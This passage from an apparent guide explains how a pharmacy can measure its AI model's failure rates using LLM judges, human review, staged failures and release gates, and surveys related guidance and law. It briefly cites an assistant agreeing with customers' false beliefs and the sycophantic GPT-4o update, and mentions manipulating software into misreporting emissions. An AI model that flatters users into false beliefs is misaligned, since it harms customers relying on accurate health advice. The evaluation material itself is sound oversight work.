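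estimated rate = failure rate in the sample + w × (flag rate in the month − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the month's 10,000 conversations. In a random sample of 200, pharmacists find failures in 24% and the judge flags 22%. By chance, the sample contains slightly too many conversations of the kind the judge flags, so it probably contains slightly too many failures too. The corrected estimate, in percent, is 24 + w × (20 − 22), where the weight w controls how much the judge's verdicts count. Setting w to 1 gives 22%. The best value for this judge is about 0.7, which gives 22.6%.

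The judge can be badly biased without biasing the result, because its errors affect both flag rates equally. How much its verdicts reduce the variance depends on r, their correlation with the pharmacists' verdicts. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), when there are far more judge verdicts than human ones and the weight is right, the variance is about 1 − r² times what it would be with the human verdicts alone. At r = 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, so 200 human verdicts combined with the judge's are about as precise as 390 human verdicts alone.

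A team can work out r² in advance from the quantities it already knows:

r² = T(R − F)² / [(1 − T)F(1 − F)]

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the saving depends heavily on how common the failure is:

| Conversations that lack a warning | Correlation r | Human verdicts saved |
|---|---|---|
| 22.4% | 0.67 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% |

When failures are rare, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so they are little help in finding the failures. The weight given to the judge's verdicts also matters more. At a failure rate of 1%, using them at full weight would make the estimate's variance more than five times as large as it would be without the judge.

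In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six collections of machine translations that people had already graded. They repeatedly hid most of the human grades and tried to estimate the true difference between two translation systems. When they used only a language model as the grader, the 95% intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference about 30% of the time. When they added 20 to 200 human grades, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human grades alone.

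Their results also support testing two versions of an assistant on the same questions. Using different questions for each raised the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the collection. They warn that the usual significance test can produce too many false alarms when there are few human verdicts.

The sample has to be random. If pharmacists choose the conversations that look interesting, the correction no longer works. The pharmacy also shouldn't rely too much on a small pilot to decide how many conversations to grade, because a pilot that overstates r² leads to too few human reviews (*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, 2026).

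*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes an even simpler way to get the same saving. The evaluator groups replies by the judge's score, samples from each group in proportion to its size, and weights each group's average human score by the group's size. For the pharmacy's sample of 200, that means 40 flagged conversations and 160 unflagged ones. With a pass-or-fail judge, this also reduces the variance to 1 − r² times that of an ordinary random sample, and nobody has to choose a weight.

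If the pharmacy has paid for 200 new verdicts, it shouldn't use them only to measure recall and the false-alarm rate. With this judge, the correction formula would then give a variance about 22% larger than counting the failures in the sample would. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction formula to improve on human verdicts alone. On an easier benchmark, an inexpensive judge was accurate enough.

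### A limit on the savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, an unbiased method can use its verdicts to at most double the value of each human verdict, however many conversations the judge grades. The limit follows because r², the squared correlation between judge and human verdicts, can't exceed 0.5 under that condition.

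Suppose 900 of the assistant's 1,000 replies are acceptable, and the judge classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. There are then 100 failures and 100 mistakes by the judge. If the judge catches every failure, all its mistakes are false alarms, so half of its 200 flags are wrong. In this best case, r² (the squared correlation between judge and human verdicts) is 0.44, and combining 200 human verdicts with the judge's gives an estimate of the failure rate as precise as one from 360 human verdicts alone. If half of the judge's mistakes are missed failures, the combined estimate is only as precise as one from about 250.

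Dorner and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On the multiple-choice questions it was often well below two. The gain was somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities, but it still stayed below two when the judge graded a stronger model.

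The models in that experiment are old, but newer judges can also disagree with people so often that they save few human verdicts. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If each comparison were a choice between two equally popular answers, r would be about 0.37 and the judge would reduce the number of human verdicts needed by only 13%.

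The proof depends on several assumptions, and a team may be able to avoid some of them:

- **The judge is no better at grading than the assistant is at answering.** This is often false when the judge has evidence or a narrow question that makes grading easier. A judge that only has to look for one listed warning may make far fewer mistakes than an assistant that has to remember it. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from twofold to fourfold.
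- **People grade a uniformly random sample.** Sampling separately from easy and hard cases can help, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments the judge still rarely saved more than half of the human verdicts that such a sample would otherwise need.
- **The method is unbiased.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead sets limits on how bad the judge's error rates can be and estimates the failure rate within them. This accepts a small bias in exchange for less variance, so the result is only as trustworthy as the limits.

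The pharmacy has the best chance of avoiding the first assumption, because it can make the judge's task easier by supplying leaflets and lists of drug interactions. Without these, it should plan to save perhaps a third of the time its pharmacists spend measuring failure rates, not nine tenths.

The limit applies to measuring a failure rate, but the judge can still help find failures to fix. When 10% of conversations lack a warning, 58% of the conversations the judge flags really do lack one. A pharmacist who reads flagged conversations therefore finds almost six times as many failures per hour as one who reads randomly chosen conversations.

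### Letting the judge decide the easy cases

Sometimes the pharmacy needs a verdict on every conversation, for instance to decide which customers to contact. It can then use escalation, where the judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a stronger judge or a person.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version with a statistical guarantee. They tested it on comparisons of two summaries or chatbot answers, but the same steps work for pass-or-fail verdicts:

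1. People grade a calibration set, usually 500 items in the paper, and the judge grades the same items and gives a confidence score for each.
2. The team chooses how often the judge must agree with people, such as 85% of the time.
3. Starting with only the most confident verdicts, a program gradually lowers the confidence threshold. At each step it calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be.
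4. It stops before that figure exceeds the permitted 15%. In use, the judge decides only the cases above the threshold.

Getting a reliable confidence score from a judge model is difficult. Judges that stated their own confidence greatly overestimated how often people would agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge examples of several people's preferences, asked it to grade as each person would, and used the agreement between those verdicts as the confidence score. This roughly halved the error in GPT-4's confidence scores.

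On chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85%, a chain of three judges decided 63% of the cases and left the rest undecided. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, in line with the 90% the researchers had set. The simplest version of the method cost about a third less than having GPT-4 grade everything once, but the version that imitates five people cost almost three times as much. People agreed with one another less often on the undecided cases, so a single pharmacist's verdict may not settle them.

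The guarantee covers average agreement on the cases the judge decides, but it doesn't limit how many failures the judge misses. Suppose the pharmacy requires 95% agreement and the judge decides 800 of 1,000 conversations. The judge can be wrong on 40 of those 800, and all 40 could be conversations with missing warnings that it confidently passed.

Another judge can't correct those errors if it never receives the cases. It might not correct them even if it did, because judges tend to share their most confident mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. The pharmacy should therefore set a separate limit for confident passes and have pharmacists read a random sample of them. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of confident passes contain a failure, the pharmacists would have to read about 150 and find no failures.

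The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. It held when Jung and colleagues calibrated the judges on some chatbots and tested them on others, but a major change to the assistant is still a good reason to calibrate again.

A team shouldn't calculate the assistant's failure rate only from cases where the judge is confident. Dorner and colleagues note that this can bias the result if the judge is less confident about some systems than others. People can still check doubtful cases more often, provided that every conversation has some chance of a human check and the team corrects for the unequal chances. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) found that checking doubtful cases more often saves the most when some cases are much harder for the judge than others.

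### What a given precision costs

Judge verdicts on short texts cost a small fraction of a cent. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o gave 3,766 verdicts on 500 responses for about $2.43. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compared labels for hate speech on TikTok, 530 human labels cost $44 and about 25,000 model labels cost $29. Longer tasks cost more. Fox and colleagues' single prompt for finding omissions cost about 5 cents per medical note, and the judge that Bodhwani and colleagues used cost about 60 cents per release decision.

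The cost of human review depends mostly on the length of the task and the hourly rate. The table uses the $12 an hour that Szymanski and colleagues paid lay raters, and an assumed $60 an hour for a pharmacist. As before, the estimates include three minutes to read a conversation and four more for a pharmacist to look things up.

| What the team buys | Approximate price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's verdict on one criterion | $0.0006 | *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* |
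| A judge's label for a short social media text | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| A judge's check for omissions | $0.05 | Fox and colleagues |
| A human label for a short social media text | $0.08 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| A lay rater's verdict on a conversation | $0.60 | $12 an hour, three minutes |
| A pharmacist's verdict on a conversation | $7.00 | $60 an hour (assumed), seven minutes |

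Suppose 22.4% of the pharmacy's 10,000 monthly conversations lack a warning. The pharmacy wants to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and pays 5 cents for each judge verdict.

| Route | Human verdicts | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | $500 | Gives 20%, with no sign that this is wrong |
| Lay raters alone | 740 | $440 | They may not know which warnings are missing |
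| Pharmacists alone | 740 | $5,200 | Slow |
| Judge plus a random sample graded by pharmacists | 420 | $3,400 | Needs a new sample every month |
| Correction formula, first month | 1,080 | $8,100 | Expensive to set up |
| Correction formula, later months | None | $500 | Wrong if the judge's error rates change |

The lay raters and the judge alone don't provide the required precision, because more verdicts wouldn't remove their bias. Of the other methods, the random sample costs the least for a single month, about a third less than using pharmacists alone. The correction formula becomes cheaper overall in the third month, but only if the assistant, the judge and the customers stay much the same. Any mistake in the original error rates would also skew every later month's result in the same direction.

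Escalation is a poor way to measure a rate. If the judge escalated 37% of conversations, as in Jung and colleagues' test, pharmacists would have to read 3,700 of them, and the month's evaluation would cost about $26,000. That is reasonable only if the pharmacy needs a verdict on every conversation, in which case it is less than the $70,000 it would cost to have pharmacists read them all.

The pharmacy doesn't have to judge every conversation either. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the best share of judged conversations to send to people:

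best share = √[(judge price / human price) × D / (V − D)]

D is the share of conversations on which judge and human disagree, and V is the variance of the human verdicts, T(1 − T). The formula uses the judge's verdicts at full weight, and at the pharmacy's prices it gives about 11%, compared with 4% in the table. With the better weight of 0.7, judging 5,000 conversations and having pharmacists check about 440 would lower the cost to roughly $3,300. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method for teams with several judges that relies mainly on the cheaper ones when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows.

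Under the formula, using people alone is better when D is larger than V. This happens with the pharmacy's judge when only 1% of conversations lack a warning. Even with the best weight, the judge then barely pays for itself. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point would cost about $10,600 with pharmacists alone. Having the judge assess 10,000 conversations would cost $500 and reduce the pharmacists' cost by about $650.

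## Dividing the budget by risk

The most dangerous failures are usually rare, and a judge saves the least human effort in measuring the rate of rare failures. The pharmacy also has to divide its reviewers' time among six kinds of failure. Suppose it now handles 50,000 conversations a month and can pay for 160 hours of review, roughly one full-time employee. If it divided those hours equally, rudeness would get as much review time as wrong doses.

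A better division takes four steps:

1. Score each failure class for severity, frequency, whether the harm can be undone and whether the customer would notice.
2. Set the highest failure rate that the pharmacy would tolerate.
3. Choose a method and a sample that could show whether the assistant stays below that rate.
4. Decide which failures block a release and which ones the team watches for afterwards.

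### Scoring the failures

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how two companies started identifying risks. CREX, whose software produces carbon reports for hotels, listed how customers would use it, then asked which risks applied and which mattered. Its main concern was incorrect emissions figures, but it also worried that someone might manipulate the software into reporting zero emissions. Changi Airport Group started with the harm it feared its customer-service chatbot could do to users' safety, public trust and the company's reputation. It turned these concerns into six categories, such as misinformation and physical harm, and a testing company used a model to search for bad replies in each.

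IMDA's guide treats a failure as more severe if it affects health, vulnerable people or other connected systems. It treats a failure as more likely if customers can type anything and nobody checks the output before it takes effect. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms, notes that people tolerate fewer errors in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot. The pharmacy's assistant does both jobs, so a single pass mark would be too strict for answers about refunds or too lenient for answers about doses.

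The pharmacy's scores might look like this. The monthly counts and the limits are assumptions.

| Failure | Severity | Cases a month | Can the harm be undone? | Would the customer notice? | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | High | 100 | Not once the customer has taken it | Rarely | 1 in 1,000 replies that give a dose |
| Missing warning | Low to high | 5,000 | Sometimes, if a pharmacist calls in time | Rarely | 2% of conversations |
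| Refund promised but not made | Low | 60 | Yes | Eventually | 1% of promised refunds, all repaired within a day |
| Suicidal message mishandled | Very high | 50 | No | Rarely | 1 in 100 conversations with a suicidal customer |
| Agreement with a false belief | Moderate | 250 | Usually | No | 2% of conversations in which a customer holds one |
| Rudeness | Low | 500 | Mostly, with an apology | Yes | 2% of conversations |

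Some engineering methods multiply such scores into a single number, but this can give a rare, severe failure the same score as a common, trivial one. The scores are more useful separately. Severity and reversibility determine the tolerable failure rate, and frequency determines the sample size needed. Whether customers would notice a failure determines how far the pharmacy can rely on complaints to detect it.

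The table also shows that "missing warning" is too broad, since it covers everything from leaving out a remark about alcohol to not warning a customer on warfarin about ibuprofen. The pharmacy should split off the dangerous interactions and give them a much stricter limit. It may also have overlooked leaks of sensitive data, which are on IMDA's list of common risks. An assistant that can look up orders could reveal one customer's prescriptions to another. Reading logs may never turn up this risk if no leak has happened yet, so it's worth comparing a home-made list with a published one.

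Converting failure rates into numbers of customers helps when setting limits. Even a 0.1% failure rate means 50 conversations a month. IMDA recommends setting the limit before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. A team can still change it later for a good reason, such as another safeguard now catching the same error.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a pharmacist reads 300 random conversations and finds no wrong doses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

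highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

So 300 clean conversations show only that the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean 500 failures a month. To show that it is below 0.1%, the pharmacist needs 3,000 clean conversations. Reviewing them at the earlier estimate of seven minutes each would take 350 hours, more than twice the whole budget. If the sample contains one failure, the pharmacist needs about 4,700 conversations to support the same conclusion.

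These figures are also valid only if the pharmacist notices every failure. If a pharmacist catches only 70% of planted errors, the limit after 300 conversations in which the pharmacist finds no failures rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

There are two ways to make such a test practical. The first is to have a judge model read every reply and have people check only the ones it flags. Before a release, the pharmacy can replay 3,000 real questions about doses. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 30 correct replies, which a pharmacist could check in three and a half hours. If the pharmacist finds no wrong doses among the flagged replies, the rate of wrong doses is probably below about 0.11%. This estimate depends on the judge's recall, which the pharmacy can easily test by using a program to change the numbers in correct replies and counting how many of the altered replies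 the judge flags.

The second is to test the assistant on the situations in which the failure occurs. Mishandled suicidal messages are rare mainly because suicidal customers are rare. If one conversation in 200 involves such a customer, the pharmacy has 250 of these conversations a month, and the assistant's 50 failures are 20% of them. A test with 20 simulated or scripted customers would almost certainly reveal the problem. If a later version passes 300 such tests without a failure, it probably mishandles fewer than 1% of these conversations, or 0.005% of all conversations. Showing the same thing with random conversations would take 60,000 of them. But the test customers have to resemble real ones, including those who only hint at their intentions.

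### Finding 50 conversations in 50,000

Tests before release don't help the customers who are already talking to the assistant. If the pharmacy had clinicians read 1,000 of this month's conversations at random, at three minutes each, they would spend 50 hours and find about one of the 50 that were mishandled.

A judge model with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 45 of the 50 failures and 999 of the other 49,950 conversations. Clinicians would need 52 hours to read all 1,044, but they would find 45 failures instead of one. Clinicians should read the flagged conversations daily, since a customer may still be in danger. They would have about 35 to read each day, which would take less than two hours.

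The judge misses the other five, which are somewhere among the 48,956 conversations it passed. Clinicians can't realistically find them by sampling. Reading 1,000 of those conversations gives about a 10% chance of finding even one, and a 95% chance would require reading about 22,000, which would take 1,100 hours. Finding no failures in a sample of a few hundred passed conversations therefore provides almost no evidence about the judge's recall on a failure this rare.

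The pharmacy has to measure recall with failures that it has created or already knows about. Clinicians can take past incidents and conversations with simulated customers and rewrite the assistant's replies to break the protocol, for example by removing the question about suicide. If the judge catches 54 of 60 such conversations, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. Some of the staged failures should be subtle, or the estimate will be too high. A few can also go into the clinicians' daily queue, to check that they recognise failures the judge has flagged.

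The assumed 90% recall is higher than GPT-4 achieved in a direct test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4 and paid crowdworkers found poor summaries in SummEval, the collection of news summaries mentioned earlier. It treated the ratings of three people who had developed summarising systems as correct, and counted a rating of 3 or less out of 5 as poor.

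| Fault | Share of summaries | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision | Crowdworkers' recall | Crowdworkers' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly organised | 41% | 48% | 79% | 22% | 46% |
| Unimportant details | 21% | 69% | 44% | 17% | 24% |
| Claims the article doesn't support | 10% | 71% | 65% | 17% | 8% |
| Bad grammar or formatting | 7% | 43% | 52% | 30% | 9% |

The crowdworkers' flags were hardly better than chance. The developers found unsupported claims in 8% of the summaries flagged for that fault, compared with 10% of all summaries. GPT-4 was much better but missed between 29% and 57% of the poor summaries. Li and colleagues point out that a developer who relied on it to find badly organised summaries would find only half of them, and would have to read the unflagged summaries to find the others.

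Combining three strong models raised F1 (a single score for precision and recall) for poor summaries by only 0.02 to 0.03 over the best single model, and combining three weaker models sometimes lowered it. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

The faults in this test were also far more common than the pharmacy's severe failures. GPT-4's figures for unsupported claims imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If the model had the same recall and false-alarm rate on a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, its precision would fall from 65% to about 2%.

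### Sharing out 160 hours

With these estimates, the pharmacy might spend its hours as follows:

| Failure | How reviewers spend the time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal message mishandled | Clinicians read 1,044 flagged conversations (52 hours) and write 60 staged failures (10) | 62 |
| Wrong dose | Pharmacists check about 190 flags from live conversations (22) and 57 from tests before a release (7) | 29 |
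| Missing warning | Pharmacists grade 150 random conversations (17.5) and extend the list of interactions (8.5) | 26 |
| Agreement with a false belief | Pharmacists confirm 60 flagged simulated conversations (7) and talk freely to the new version (8) | 15 |
| Anything not on the list | A pharmacist reads 300 random conversations without a checklist | 15 |
| Rudeness | Lay raters grade 200 random conversations | 10 |
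| Refund promised but not made | Someone reads the 60 conversations in which a program found a missing refund | 3 |

Missing warnings are by far the most common failure, but they get less than half as much time as suicidal messages, partly because extra reading wouldn't change what the pharmacy does next. With the judge's help, 150 human verdicts put the rate of missing warnings at 10%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. The limit is 2%, so the assistant clearly needs repair. Once repairs bring the rate close to 2%, precision will matter more, and measuring the rate to within 1 percentage point would take about 660 verdicts, or 77 hours.

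The hours clinicians spend reviewing suicidal messages won't fall much as the assistant improves. If repairs reduce the failures from 50 to 5, the judge will still flag about 1,000 conversations, because nearly all its flags are false alarms. The pharmacy can save time only by improving the judge or setting it to flag fewer conversations. Suppose there are still 50 failures, and a stricter setting catches 80% of them and flags only 0.5% of acceptable conversations. Clinicians would then spend 14.5 hours reading 290 conversations, but the judge would miss five more failures than at the original setting. Keeping the original setting therefore takes about 7.5 extra hours of reading for each additional failure found. That time is probably justified when a customer is suicidal, but it wouldn't be for rudeness.

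At 5 cents a verdict, using the judge to check every conversation for one failure costs $2,500 a month, as much as about 42 hours of a pharmacist's time at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. The pharmacy could limit the dose judge to the 10,000 or so replies that give a dose, which would cost $500. For missing warnings, the judge only needs to check a random sample, because the aim is to measure a rate. The pharmacy needs to check every conversation for suicidal messages because it wants to find each customer who sends one, but a cheaper first pass may be enough if it catches as many of the staged failures as the judge does.

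The 15 hours without a checklist are the easiest to cut, but cutting them would probably be the most unwise choice, because every other row covers a problem the pharmacy already knows about. Three hundred random conversations will probably include at least one example of any failure that affects more than 1% of customers, though the person reading them still has to recognise it.

IMDA also suggests that teams without the resources for the full set of tests run everything once, then repeat a smaller set, such as the prompts that produced borderline replies. This is a good way to find faults, but the repeats don't belong in the failure rate, because the team chose those prompts for being difficult.

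### What blocks a release

A failure belongs in the release gate if it is severe or can't be undone, and if the pharmacy can provoke it in a test. Wrong doses, dangerous drug interactions, mishandled suicidal messages and giving in to a customer's false belief all qualify. Simulated customers can test the last of these cheaply. Missing refunds are less serious, but the outcome checks cost so little that the pharmacy may as well run them before every release too.

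IMDA calls the strictest limits "hard-gates". For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, it recommends zero failures on the prepared tests, while acknowledging that the assistant may still fail in unusual cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a hard gate with an ordinary threshold. It has 1,600 test prompts, and a chatbot passes by default if at least 95% of its replies are safe. That allows up to 80 unsafe replies, which could all be on the same dangerous subject. Agencies therefore have to investigate any failure on high-stakes subjects, such as harmful specialist advice, whatever the overall score.

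A zero-failure rule becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. An assistant that mishandles 5% of suicidal customers has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests without a failure, while one that mishandles 1% has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 tests. A developer under pressure might run those 100 tests again, and three attempts would give the same assistant a 75% chance of passing at least once. The pharmacy should set the number of tests in advance, investigate any failure, and test the repaired version on new cases as well as the old ones.

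Where no absolute limit makes sense, IMDA suggests comparing the new version with the old one, with similar products or with people doing the same job. If a gate only compares each version with the previous one and can't detect a drop of 1 percentage point, it could let through five such drops in a row. Keeping a fixed limit as well prevents this. The gate also needs to allow for unquantified objections, since the GPT-4o update passed its numerical tests while experienced testers felt uneasy about it.

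### What to watch afterwards

Some failures depend on real customers, so the pharmacy can only watch for them after release. It can't write a test for confusion nobody has foreseen, and simulated customers are poor judges of rudeness.

A gradual release, in which a new version first serves a small share of customers, works well for catching common failures. If the new version handles 5% of conversations for a month, that is 2,500 conversations. At the current rates, the assistant will be rude in about 25 of them, so a doubling to 50 would be obvious. But it will mishandle a suicidal message in only two or three, and a doubling to five could easily be chance. A small trial therefore can't replace pre-release tests for the rarest failures.

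Even figures for all customers vary by chance. If the judge and the clinicians confirm 45 mishandled conversations in an average month, a monthly count between about 32 and 58 is consistent with no change. But the pharmacy shouldn't wait for a significant rise before acting, because each confirmed case is a reason to contact the customer, find the cause and add a similar conversation to the release tests.

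The best way to monitor refunds is for staff to check every day for promised refunds that are missing from the payments database, and issue them. A missed refund then reaches the customer a day late, so the pharmacy can tolerate this failure more often than a wrong dose.

### Official guidance and law

By December 2026, official guidance described optional methods, while the main laws required results or records and let developers choose the method. None of the sources below requires a choice between judge models, simulated users and human review.

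The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several voluntary documents on evaluating AI. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft with advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It says automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose, but recommends them to organisations with little time, expertise or money. In a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

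A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the pharmacy needs. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). The pharmacy would still have to decide how many wrong doses are too many.

Government AI institutes in several countries have also agreed on good practice for automated evaluations. But Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, or tests of agents that use tools. It therefore leaves out much of the pharmacy's work, including its refund tests.

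IMDA's guide is the most specific about methods. It explains how to compare replies with reference answers or source documents, split long answers into claims, and provoke failures over several turns. It encourages people to review samples of a judge model's verdicts, especially on subjective matters. It is also voluntary and leaves most thresholds to the organisation.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main testing duties don't apply yet. Providers of "high-risk" systems will have to test them before release against metrics and thresholds that the providers choose in advance. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the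 new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

An assistant that answers questions about orders and leaflets may well not count as high-risk, but one that assesses symptoms could qualify as a medical device, so the pharmacy would need legal advice. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explanation from Slovenia's communications regulator, the regulation that postponed other deadlines also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

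California's *SB 243*, which the governor approved in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. As approved, the law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant.

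Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law doesn't define the phrase, so operators have to decide for themselves what qualifies. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature.

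The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety on its own. A chatbot that recognises half of its suicidal users will make about half as many referrals as one that recognises them all, so a low number could mean either fewer users in danger or worse detection.
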